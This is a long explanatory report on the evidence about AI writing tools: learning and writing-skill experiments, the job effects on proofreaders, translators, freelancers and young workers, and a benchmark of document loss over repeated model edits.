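A research assistant read the students' ChatGPT conversations and sorted the students by whether ChatGPT had explained the topic, written for them, or done both. The table gives each group's difference from the students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

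| Students | Number | First test | First essay (AI allowed) | Test a week later | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone allowed AI, including those who didn't use it | 107 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Used it as a tutor | 46 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Did both | 20 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Had it write for them | 7 | 0.29 | 1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best essays in the first session. On the test a week later, they did slightly worse than students who had never had AI, while those who had used it as a tutor kept most of their gain.

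This is the pattern people worry about, but it rests on seven students. They also chose how to use ChatGPT, and a student who doesn't care about carbon capture may be more likely both to have it write the essay and to forget the topic. The grouping is also uncertain, since a language model that sorted the same conversations put 18 students in the ghostwriting group.

Other experiments give firmer support because learners were randomly assigned to different ways of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In one, some learners had a version that withheld the answers. In four of the six, learners steered towards doing their own thinking scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In the other two, the steering made no clear difference to learning.

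#### What happens when people can stop early

Both groups at Middlebury spent about 33 minutes on the task, so the experiment shows what students learn in a fixed amount of time. Students allowed AI spent a little less of that time writing and a little more reading and searching. Outside experiments, people often use a chatbot to finish sooner. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that a chatbot can answer, and they later did worse on supervised tests. A chatbot could therefore help students who study just as long with it but hurt those who use it to stop sooner.

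The Middlebury tests measured knowledge of a topic, not skill in writing. The unaided essay measures that skill more directly, and graders rated its style and clarity 0.27 standard deviations higher among students who had been allowed to use AI. But people write more clearly about things they understand, so the higher ratings may reflect the same gain in knowledge.

### Practising on cover letters

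Lira and colleagues tested writing skill directly, with a task close to rewording. In their first experiment, 2,238 adults rewrote a bad cover letter and took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words. After the lesson, the researchers randomly assigned them to rewrite another letter with an AI tool that applied the principles, to rewrite it alone, or to skip the practice. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI, on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

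People who had practised with the AI tool scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on the final letter than people who had practised alone, and 0.47 higher than those who hadn't practised. The advantage was just as large the next day. The AI group had put in less effort, with about a quarter as many keystrokes. People who had practised alone did no better the next day than people who had skipped practice. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 outsiders, almost two thirds expected practising alone to teach more than practising with AI.

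The second experiment compared the tool with professional editors, who had an average of 25 years' experience and sent back a revised letter with comments. People who had practised with the AI tool scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than those who got the editors' help, and 0.46 higher than those who had searched Google for examples and tips. In the third experiment, people who only read a letter the tool had revised improved as much as people who had used the tool. Lira and colleagues conclude that the tool teaches by example. A good example can apparently make up for less effort, at least for a skill that readers can see in the finished text.

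The scores probably exaggerate the gain. GPT-4o graded the letters on the same five principles that the tool followed, so anyone who imitated the tool's style earned marks for it. Other readers saw pairs of letters and chose the one more likely to lead to an interview, and their preference was weaker. In the first experiment, they picked the letters of people who had practised with AI 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for people who had practised alone. In the second, they liked the letters of the AI group and the editors' group equally.

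The participants had also just had a lesson, had a paid test to do, and used the tool only once. A manager who has a chatbot reword her email gets a similar example, a better version of her own text. She can learn from it if she compares the two versions, but if she has twenty more emails to answer, she may send it without comparing them.

### Less effort and the brain study

The best-known evidence that AI weakens writers comes from the MIT Media Lab. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 participants write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools, each using the same method in three sessions. The participants were students from universities around Boston and had 20 minutes for each essay, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* (2025). Electrode caps recorded electrical activity in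 their brains, and the researchers calculated how strongly activity in different regions was connected.

In a study by Kosmyna and colleagues, the group that wrote essays with ChatGPT had the weakest brain connectivity, felt the least ownership of their essays, and had trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched methods. Those who had used ChatGPT and now wrote alone still had weaker connectivity than people who had written alone from the start. The researchers called this lingering effect "cognitive debt".

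None of these measures tests writing skill. Kosmyna told *Nature* (in an article reprinted by *Scientific American*) that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can mean that someone is engaged, working inefficiently or overwhelmed. She also warned against reading the study as evidence that ChatGPT makes people stupid. It's no surprise that people can't quote sentences ChatGPT wrote for them, and this doesn't show that they have become worse at writing their own.

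In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) question the original study's results. They calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Some comparisons between essay topics use two to four essays per group. The original researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how they had allowed for false positives. In the fourth session, participants wrote about a topic they had already written about, so familiarity could explain some of the changes. The original paper is also inconsistent about which group quoted its essays better in that session.

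Stanković and colleagues also point out that the search-engine group quoted its essays as accurately as the group with no tools. If handing work to a tool always built up cognitive debt, the search-engine group should have done worse. Together with the cover-letter experiments, where people put in less effort and learned more, this suggests that measuring effort is a poor substitute for testing people without the tool.

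### From writing to directing and checking

Some researchers think the work has changed, and that people who use AI now need to be good at instructing the model and judging its output. They usually cite a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, which *Who Thinks First?* (2026) summarises. Workers described moving from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting the model's answers into their work, and from carrying out tasks to overseeing them. People with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people with more confidence in their own ability kept scrutinising what the AI produced.

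The survey relies on workers' own accounts of their effort, and it can't show what causes what. Trusting AI may make people careless, but they may also trust it most on easy tasks that need little thought.

Evidence on what people do is mixed. At Middlebury, editing was the only writing activity that took up more of students' time when they could use AI, which fits a shift towards checking. But *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) says that users often accept AI text with few changes, as most of Noy and Zhang's participants did. Many users also give the AI little direction. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, 40 percent of the 297 participants pasted in the assignment's wording as their prompt, although the best texts earned a bonus. The shift to directing and checking may describe careful users better than typical ones.

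#### Has anyone measured checking?

Researchers have started to measure how well people direct language models. *Metacognitive Scaffolds* scored people's prompts on 13 criteria, including whether they stated the audience and whether they divided the work into steps.

Research on checking is harder to find. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) calls critical thinking about AI output "empirically underexplored and conceptually underdefined" and develops a questionnaire to measure it. But a questionnaire records what people believe about their own habits, and *Metacognitive Scaffolds* cites an experiment in which people's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between groups, although their measured performance differed a lot.

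A direct test of checking skill would give people a model's text with known errors, then count the errors they catch and the correct sentences they spoil. For rewording, the errors should include changes of meaning, such as a missing condition or a complaint turned into a polite question. None of the writing experiments above included such a test, so there is little evidence on whether people get better at checking with practice.

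### Tools that make people think first

If people learn less when they accept a model's text without thinking, a tool could make them think before it answers, which designers call "productive friction". *Who Thinks First?* argues that delegating mental work does the most damage when people hand over ideas or judgement before forming their own view.

*Metacognitive Scaffolds* tested this kind of friction with two business texts, a proposal on a four-day week for city employees and a plan for introducing hybrid work. For the first text, half the participants had to answer panels of questions before GPT-5.3 wrote a draft. The questions covered what they wanted to say, who would read it and what the reader should do, and then how to divide up the task. Nobody had the panels for the second text.

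| | With panels on the first text | Without panels |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first text | 27.8 | 16.4 |
| Minutes on the second text | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Prompt score on the second text (out of 39) | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Named the topic of the first text three days later | 65% | 46% |
| Named the topic of the second text three days later | 54% | 38% |

After the panels were removed, the group that had worked with them wrote texts that scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on the first task and 0.21 higher on the second. GPT-5.4 scored the texts, and human raters who read a fifth of them found a larger advantage. A single session with the panels seems to have taught people to give a model clearer instructions, at least for the next half hour.

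The memory results are striking because the test was easy. Participants got credit for naming the topic of either text, yet more than half of those who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't name the topic of the first. But only about half of the participants answered the follow-up survey, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

With the panels, people rated the AI as less helpful, felt less in control and found the work more demanding. Many would probably switch such a feature off if they could. *Metacognitive Scaffolds* notes the same problem in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions*, where the feature that reduced over-reliance most was not the one people found most helpful.

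Because everyone used a chatbot for both texts, the experiment can't show whether the panels protect people's ability to write without one. Other studies cited in *Metacognitive Scaffolds* suggest the simpler approach of starting without the model. When people had enough time, beginning a task alone and using the model later preserved their critical thinking and their memory of the material. Students who came up with their own ideas before consulting a model gained most on a later task without it.

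Rewording already follows this order, since the writer drafts before she asks for help. If these results hold at work, a writer should lose less skill by having a model polish her own email than by having it write the email. She would still lose practice at revising.

### Evidence from workers

Most of the evidence comes from students or paid online participants who used AI for a few minutes or hours.

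| Study | People | Time with AI | What it measured with the tool | What it measured later without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 students | Up to 35 minutes | Essay quality | Knowledge and essay quality, up to a week later |
| Lira and colleagues | About 7,200 adults in three experiments | A few minutes | Letter quality and effort | Letter quality, up to a day later |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | 54 participants | Three short essays | Brain activity and ability to quote | The same, in one unaided session |
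| *Metacognitive Scaffolds* | 297 workers | One session | Text quality and prompts | Memory of the topic, three days later |

None of them followed people who already wrote well and used AI every day for months, which is how someone would lose a skill.

Contractor and Reyes summarise a few studies of later unaided performance among workers and other adults, which disagree. Autor and colleagues found in 2026 that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The summary gives no reason, but senior lawyers may be better able to see what makes a draft good. In the Argentinian experiment by Cruces and colleagues, adults with less education kept some of their gains in a follow-up task without AI. Shen and Tamkin found in 2026 that programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar set of programming tools did substantially worse on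 a later test without it. Programmers who asked the AI to explain its code did better than those who had it do the work.

*Metacognitive Scaffolds* cites an observational study suggesting that experienced professionals can lose skill when they use AI in their ordinary work. After working with AI that helps detect abnormal growths, doctors who perform colonoscopies did worse without it, though spotting a growth on a screen is very different from wording a letter.

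#### A study that would settle the question

In a convincing study, researchers would first test office workers without AI, asking them to write a difficult email, shorten a report, and look for planted errors in a model's draft. They would then randomly assign the workers to three groups for a year. One group would have a model draft their texts, another would write first and have the model reword the result, and a third would do their routine writing without a model. The researchers would repeat the unaided tests every few months, with graders who don't know which group each person is in.

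The study would need roughly 400 people in each group, and more if some drop out, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the gains that remained after a week at Middlebury. That is feasible, since the Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment was several times larger, though it never tested anyone's writing without the tool.

Keeping the third group away from AI for a year would be the hardest part, because people have chatbots on their phones. Researchers could drop that group and compare only the drafting and rewording groups, but then they couldn't tell whether both had got worse. New employees would need separate analysis, because someone who has never learned to write a difficult email has no skill to lose. For them, researchers would have to test whether they ever learn it.

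## What happens to people whose job is text?

A manager who has a chatbot reword her emails saves a few minutes a day, but a copy editor may lose clients who can now use a chatbot instead. Copywriters, proofreaders and translators are also paid to work on text, and many clerks spend much of their day on forms and letters. New technology had already changed some of this work before ChatGPT.

### Proofreaders and translators before ChatGPT

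A proofreader's main job used to be comparing an author's manuscript with the typeset version and marking the typesetter's mistakes. Digital proofs made this unnecessary. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), in a blog post on Autor's research, writes that proofreaders now work more like copy editors, helping authors with grammar, punctuation and structure.

The change appears in official job descriptions. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), a report on a talk Autor gave at Stanford University, notes that placing the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board was removed from the list of proofreaders' tasks, and consulting reference books on grammar and composition was added. Autor said, "Proofreading used to mean spell-checking. Now it's about helping people write."

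Compared with 1980, the United States had 17 percent fewer proofreaders in 2000 and 60 percent fewer in 2018, according to slides that Autor and Thompson (2026) used to present their research. Proofreaders' hourly pay rose by 44 percent between 1980 and 2018, compared with 20 percent in other occupations. The slides give the fall in their number after 2000 as 43 percent, but that is 60 minus 17. Measured against the number of proofreaders in 2000, the fall was about 52 percent.

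Better software probably doesn't explain all of this. Newspapers and printers were also cutting staff in those years. Average pay also rises when the lowest-paid people leave an occupation, even if nobody who stays gets a raise.

Years before ChatGPT, translation agencies were asking translators to correct first drafts produced by software, which the trade calls post-editing. Agencies usually pay less per word for this than for translating from scratch, because they expect it to take less time. A translator's hourly earnings fall if her rate per word drops by a larger percentage than the time she spends on each word.

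Suppose a translator works at 500 words an hour and charges 10 cents a word, earning $50 an hour. The professional translators in Merali's experiment took 31 percent less time with a language model, which would raise her speed to about 725 words an hour. She would then earn more per hour than before if the agency paid at least 7 cents a word, but less if it paid 6. She would also need about 45 percent more text to work the same hours.

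Freelancers in other trades face the same problem. Accounts from Bangladeshi freelancers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* suggest that working faster doesn't protect income for long, because once clients have the same tools, they base the price on the faster time.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The paper behind the slides, *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), tries to explain why automation raises pay in some occupations and lowers it in others. Autor and Thompson assume that everyone in an occupation has to do all of its tasks that machines don't do, and that a worker can do any task up to her own level of expertise but none above it.

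The model ranks every task by difficulty from 0 to 1. Suppose the hardest task in copy editing is at 0.6, and machines can do every task up to difficulty I. A person with expertise e can work as a copy editor if either e or I is at least 0.6.

When I is 0.3, machines do the easier part of the job. Only people with expertise of 0.6 or more can do the rest, and each of them gets more done, so their pay rises. Pay keeps rising until I reaches 0.6, when the machine can do the hardest task and anybody can be a copy editor. People then enter the occupation and pay drops. The same technology can therefore raise pay in an occupation for years before lowering it.

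Autor and Thompson also expect an occupation to employ fewer people when automation removes only its easy tasks, because beginners who could have done those tasks no longer qualify. Figures for four occupations from 1980 to 2018 illustrate the pattern.

| Occupation | What machines took over | Change in hourly pay | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Filing and simple arithmetic | +39% | −32% |
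| Proofreaders | Comparing proofs with the manuscript | +44% | −60% |
| Inventory clerks | Stock tracking and price calculations | −13% | +175% |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | Knowing the routes | +16% | +249% |

Taxi drivers' pay rose, but by less than the 20 percent rise in other occupations. Navigation software is only part of the reason, since services such as Uber let people carry passengers without the licence that cities used to require.

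To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018 and identified the tasks that had been dropped or added. They rated how expert each task was by the words in its description, assuming that specialists use words other people rarely need. "Makes beds" scores very low, and reinstalling plumbing and rigging connections scores high. Autor and Thompson report that when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18 percent and its employment tended to fall.

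When an occupation loses many tasks, easy or hard, the effect is like a fall in demand for the occupation, and it can outweigh the arrival of new, less expert workers. If the main change is in how difficult the remaining work is, pay and employment should move in opposite directions. If the main change is that there is less work, employment should fall without a rise in pay.

### Which case is rewording?

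Rewording is an easy task for a manager but the expert part of a copy editor's job. After digital proofs arrived, proofreaders took on work such as correcting grammar and helping people write, which are among the tasks language models do best. Spell-checking automated the least skilled part of the job, and language models can now do the most skilled part, or come close.

If so, the theory predicts lower pay for copy editors and more people doing copy editing. But many of these people won't be copy editors. A manager who has a chatbot tidy her report is doing her own copy editing, and employment statistics still count her as a manager. Doing another occupation's work this way is common. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* cites an OpenAI finding that, among work messages to ChatGPT about occupation-specific tasks, 43.5 percent concern a task that traditionally belongs to an occupation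 other than the user's. Similarly, a fifth of workers in Epoch AI's survey had moved a task from a colleague or contractor to AI.

The work that remains may still be hard, because somebody has to notice when a polished sentence no longer says what the author meant. A good copy editor is better at this than most authors. If clients value that skill, copy editing could become a smaller and better-paid occupation, as proofreading did. If clients don't notice the errors, or don't think them worth paying to avoid, copy editors won't be paid for the skill.

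Translators are in a stronger position in one respect. A client who doesn't read Korean can't check a Korean translation, so checking it still takes someone who knows both languages. The client may risk an unchecked translation for a brochure, but probably not for a contract.

Autor and Thompson's model also assumes that customers buy a lot more of something when it gets cheaper. They acknowledge that an occupation could shrink instead if cheaper output satisfies demand. This seems likely for some kinds of text, since a company that gets its "About Us" page for free doesn't need a second one. Their data end in 2018, so they can't show which case applies to language models.

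### Freelance work after ChatGPT

Freelance websites are a good place to look for AI's early effects because clients can stop posting small jobs at any time without dismissing anyone. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* gives this as a reason to study Upwork, one of the largest of these sites. In ordinary employment, AI may take over some of a worker's tasks without replacing her, so conventional statistics may not show the early effects.

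Most of the studies compare work that ChatGPT can do with work it can't, before and after its release on 30 November 2022. If the two kinds of work would otherwise have followed the same trend, any gap that opens between them is due to ChatGPT. That assumption is hard to prove, but the studies use different websites, periods and comparison groups, which makes it less likely that the same error explains all their results.

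Two studies count job postings. *Who Is AI Replacing?* compares postings for writing and coding jobs with postings for jobs that need manual skills. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues sorted postings into groups of related skills and compared demand for each group with its expected trend. Two other studies follow freelancers. *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (2023) compares individual translators with similar freelancers in construction design. Hui, Reshef and Zhou, whose results del Rio-Chanona and colleagues summarise in their review, follow Upwork freelancers in more and less exposed occupations.

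| Study | Data | Change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Is AI Replacing?* | 1.4 million postings, July 2021 to July 2023 | 21% fewer postings for writing and coding together within eight months; 30% fewer for writing |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Over 3 million postings, about a year before and a year after | 20 to 50% less demand for skills that ChatGPT can replace |
| *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* | 2,276 freelancers after matching | 30% lower earnings from translation jobs |
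| Hui and colleagues | Freelancers on Upwork | 2% fewer jobs and 5% lower earnings in exposed occupations |

The figure for writing alone comes from The Decoder, which reports the breakdown by type of work. CSH, the research institute of one of the co-authors, summarizes the study by Teutloff and colleagues in *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?* According to this summary, postings for "About Us" pages fell by half. Translation postings fell by 30 percent for Western languages and by around 20 percent for others, possibly because ChatGPT was weaker in languages with less text to learn from.

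Free translation software had existed for more than a decade by then, so these translators had already lost whatever work clients were willing to leave to it. They stayed in business, but then lost more work to ChatGPT.

The losses Hui and colleagues found are much smaller than those in the other studies. This may be partly because they tracked people, while the posting studies tracked a type of job. A writer who finds fewer blog posts to write can take on other work. The occupations Hui and colleagues call exposed probably also include many people whose work ChatGPT did badly in 2023.

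#### Who lost most

Jobs lasting one to three weeks declined most in the study by Teutloff and colleagues. This fits the theory that AI can more easily take over tasks that require little knowledge of the client's business. For example, a product description needs only a paragraph of facts, while someone who has written a firm's annual report for six years has learned things about the firm that nobody has written down.

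A good reputation didn't protect freelancers, and *From Producing to Validating* cites suggestive evidence that the top-rated ones lost the most. This may be because they had more work to lose and charged more for it, so their clients saved more by switching to language models.

Demand for some other skills grew. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand rose 24 percent for machine-learning programming and nearly tripled for chatbot development. Few copywriters can build a chatbot, although *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) cites research in which ChatGPT helped freelancers move into programming. Demand for beginners fell even in growing fields, which makes it harder to change trades.

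#### Fewer jobs or cheaper jobs?

Translators had fewer translation jobs and earned less from them, whereas proofreaders' pay rose as their numbers fell, and inventory clerks' pay fell as their numbers rose. The translators' losses look more like a fall in demand, with clients giving the whole task to ChatGPT instead of hiring a translator. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), which groups freelance jobs into small markets and rates each market's exposure to language models, also finds a large fall in demand in the exposed markets.

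Little is known about what the clients did next. *Payrolls to Prompts* points out that these studies follow postings and freelancers but don't observe the firms that post the jobs. A client who stopped commissioning blog posts may have had an employee write them with ChatGPT, given up the blog, or found a cheaper writer elsewhere.

#### The latest figures

The studies above cover the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, but the decline in freelance writing has continued. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, by staff at OpenAI and Upwork, uses Upwork postings up to June 2026. Postings for content writing, which includes blog posts and product descriptions, fell more than twice as fast as postings overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, and kept falling after that. The table shows each category's share of all postings, and the last column is calculated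 from the other two.

| Work category | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Relative change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Data entry and transcription | 1.39% | 1.09% | −22% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Virtual assistance | 3.39% | 3.20% | −6% |
| Customer service and technical support | 1.12% | 1.23% | +10% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

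Of the 63 categories that OpenAI and Upwork compared, 43 fit a simple account of replacement, in which work that is common in ChatGPT conversations lost share on Upwork and work that is rare in them gained share. Customer service is one of the exceptions, since it is far more common in ChatGPT conversations than on Upwork, yet clients are still hiring for it. The table doesn't prove that ChatGPT took the work, and a falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs, since other categories may have grown.

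Writing hasn't moved into AI-related freelance work either. Among postings that ask for AI skills, the share for producing written content fell between 2023 and 2025, while the shares for videos, marketing automation and running social-media campaigns rose. Budgets for AI-related projects are about 52 percent higher than for similar work without AI, apparently in part because clients want one person to deliver a whole campaign. A copywriter who can also run the campaign may do well, but one who only writes the text is competing with a tool her client already has. Both companies benefit when people believe freelancers are adapting, so their figures on the decline in writing are easier to trust than their optimism about other freelance work.

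### Young workers on the payroll

Most people who work with text are employees, and payroll records show what has happened to them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses anonymous records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers kept only firms with records for the whole period and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could do.

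Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by 6 percent across all the firms and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as it did in the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

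The shortfall has grown, but by less than the published headline figures suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 13 percent in August 2025 and 16 percent in a later version, both from a statistical model that accounted for changes at each firm. The 19 percent figure is a direct comparison without that adjustment, and on the same measure the shortfall was already 15 percent in July 2025.

Hiring of young people into exposed jobs has fallen faster than departures from them, and firms haven't been dismissing young workers in these jobs at a higher rate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace the textbook knowledge and easily checked work that used to justify junior posts, but not what experienced staff have learned on the job. Employment of young workers fell in jobs where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, but not in jobs where they mostly work with it.

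Pay has barely changed. Autor and Thompson don't predict fewer jobs at the same pay in either of their main cases. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the effects on pay of losing easy tasks and losing hard ones may be cancelling out, or that firms are slow to change salaries. Their data also cover only base pay, not bonuses or overtime.

The evidence on clerks is fairly direct. Office clerks, bookkeepers and receptionists are among the more exposed occupations, and among occupations with few graduates, the exposed ones lost workers aged up to 30. But Bick and colleagues found that many of these clerks don't use AI. If AI is behind the fall in hiring, employers may have bought software that does the work, or expect to buy it. The evidence on writers and editors is less direct, because the published results cover broad groups and not each small occupation.

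### Objections to the payroll evidence

#### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms hire less when borrowing is expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison of young workers in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, allowing for how sensitive each occupation's employment has been to interest rates. They also allowed for education and for remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners.

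| What the researchers allowed for | Employment gap, ages 22 to 25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates made almost no difference to the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

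#### Education

Education is harder to account for. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap, and after adjusting for all three factors, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. Something other than AI, such as schooling lost in the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates' prospects. Or their jobs may have declined because AI is good at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't separate these explanations using payroll records, and they treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

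#### Timing

Jobs exposed to AI were already losing ground before ChatGPT was released. They had boomed in the pandemic, and by mid-2020 the relative position of young workers in them was 13 points above its 2018 and 2019 level. It then fell by 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the first 13 points of the fall returned it to that earlier level, around November 2022, and that the end of a boom wouldn't explain the other 17.

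This is a good reply to the claim that only the pandemic boom is unwinding. It is weaker against the possibility that firms hired too many juniors and then took several years to correct the mistake.

#### Other data

The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed jobs fell behind by 2 points in that survey, which could be due to chance, and by 13 points in ADP's records. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, which employ many people who write and edit, but disagree on education, health and public administration. ADP's clients are larger than typical firms, and young people they don't hire may find work elsewhere.

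Brynjolfsson and colleagues also classify some occupations using Anthropic's chat logs, a method that Bick and colleagues consider unreliable. The evidence that losses are concentrated where AI replaces tasks depends on those logs, but the 19 percent figure doesn't, because it uses a separate prediction of what models can do.

A reasonable reading of the payroll evidence is that AI is one cause of weak hiring of young people in exposed jobs, and that it could explain anywhere from a small part to most of the weakness.

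### How Denmark and the freelancers can both be right

Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out all but very small average effects of chatbots on earnings in Denmark, while freelance translators lost nearly a third of their earnings from translation. Both results can be true because they describe different people.

If one worker in fifty sells text for a living and loses 30 percent of her income, while nothing changes for the other forty-nine, average income falls by 0.6 percent, which is too little for the Danish study to detect. Similarly, workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample in the American payroll records, so a large fall in their employment in some jobs hardly changes total employment.

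The Danish study also surveyed people at workplaces, so it probably included few freelancers. Even if it had included more, comparing chatbot users with non-users would miss much of what a translator loses when her clients turn to ChatGPT.

Freelance work can also disappear faster than staff jobs. A client can stop buying product descriptions within a week. An employer with a permanent writer has to dismiss her, give her other work or wait for her to leave, and the fall in hiring among ADP's clients suggests that many firms wait. The Danish records stop at the end of 2024, when most people who wrote for a living in Danish firms before ChatGPT still had their jobs. The records would show little about someone who applied for such a job in 2025 and found that the firm no longer had one.

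## Can whole documents be handed over?

How much of a writer's job an employer can stop paying for depends partly on whether a model can produce whole documents, not only improve existing ones. A manager who wants a politer email gives the chatbot a finished text and one change to make, and she can compare the two versions in a few seconds. If she wants this quarter's report on late deliveries, she might use an agent, a model that carries out many steps after one instruction, and give it a folder of spreadsheets and last quarter's report. The agent has to find the right figures, work out what changed, write the text, rebuild the tables and save the file. She gets six pages and has no original to compare them with. If the agent also introduced an error into a spreadsheet, the error will still be there next quarter.

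### What people ask for and how much they leave to the model

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic used software to label the main output of each conversation in its chat app and in Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Among work conversations, 20 percent produced a document or report, 9 percent an explanation, 7 percent an email draft and 6 percent an analysis or summary. The labels describe only the output, so a report that someone pasted in for polishing probably counts as a document, just like one Claude wrote from scratch.

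The software also rated, from 1 to 5, how much Claude had to decide for itself. Translation scored near the bottom because the source text largely determines the result, while presentations, websites and games scored near the top because the user leaves many choices open.

How much people hand over depends on the product as well as the task. Claude Code, an agent built for programmers that can also write ordinary text, had more freedom than Claude in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two thirds of the average gap came from people handing over more of the work on the same task, and the rest came from differences in what they asked for. The clearest example is blog posts, which took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code.

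Claude Code users choose the most capable models more often, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, which remained when Anthropic compared sessions using the same model. The users may still differ in other ways. Even when a post took a single prompt, its author may have checked it and edited the file afterwards in another program.

#### How much use is automated

Anthropic counts much ordinary rewording as automated use. One example is asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. The automated share of use is therefore not the share of documents that people hand over whole.

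In September 2025, Anthropic reported that about 77 percent of the traffic from businesses' own programs was automated, compared with about half of conversations in the Claude app. The June report does not update these overall shares. The higher share for programs is unsurprising, because when a program sends Claude a thousand product descriptions to shorten, there is usually nobody there to discuss each one. The figure shows that firms have built rewording into their software, but not that they trust a model with a long report.

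The June report also links a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to their sessions. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. People who automated more thought AI could already do more of their work, and were more optimistic about their pay and job security. They may have learned what Claude can do by handing over whole tasks, or they may have handed them over because they already thought Claude was capable. The respondents use Claude regularly, so other workers are probably more sceptical.

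### A test of long editing jobs

DELEGATE-52, a test published by Microsoft researchers in April 2026, measures what happens to a document when a model edits it many times and nobody checks in between. It covers 52 professional fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation. Checking thousands of edited documents by hand would be too expensive, so the test uses edits that can be exactly reversed. The model makes an edit and then undoes it, and the result is compared with the original document.

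1. The model receives a document of roughly 2,000 to 4,000 words, along with some irrelevant files, and an instruction. It might have to split a ledger into one file for each type of expense.
2. In a new session, it receives its own result and the opposite instruction, which here would be to merge the files into one ledger in order of date.
3. A program written for that type of document picks out its elements, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe, and scores how much of the original content has survived, from 0 to 100. Changes of formatting don't count.
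4. The next round trip starts from whatever the last one left, with any errors still in it. Ten round trips make 20 interactions.

The researchers tested 19 models. The table shows four of them, including the best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The third column shows what would be left if every round trip had lost the same proportion as the first.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 if the loss were constant | Actual score after 20 | Runs with at least one serious failure |
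|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 47 | 66.1 | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 31 | 49.5 | 80% |

If each of the ten round trips had caused the same proportional loss as the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored about 72% (0.968 to the tenth power). Its actual score was 9 points higher, so later round trips did less damage on average than the first.

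#### Why the loss slows down

One likely reason is that some documents lose content much more easily than others. Suppose a quarter of the documents lost 12.8 percent of their content on every round trip and the others lost nothing. The average would be 96.8 after one round trip and about 81 after ten, almost exactly Gemini's scores. Real documents don't divide this neatly, and there may be other causes. For instance, a passage that is already wrong can't be lost a second time.

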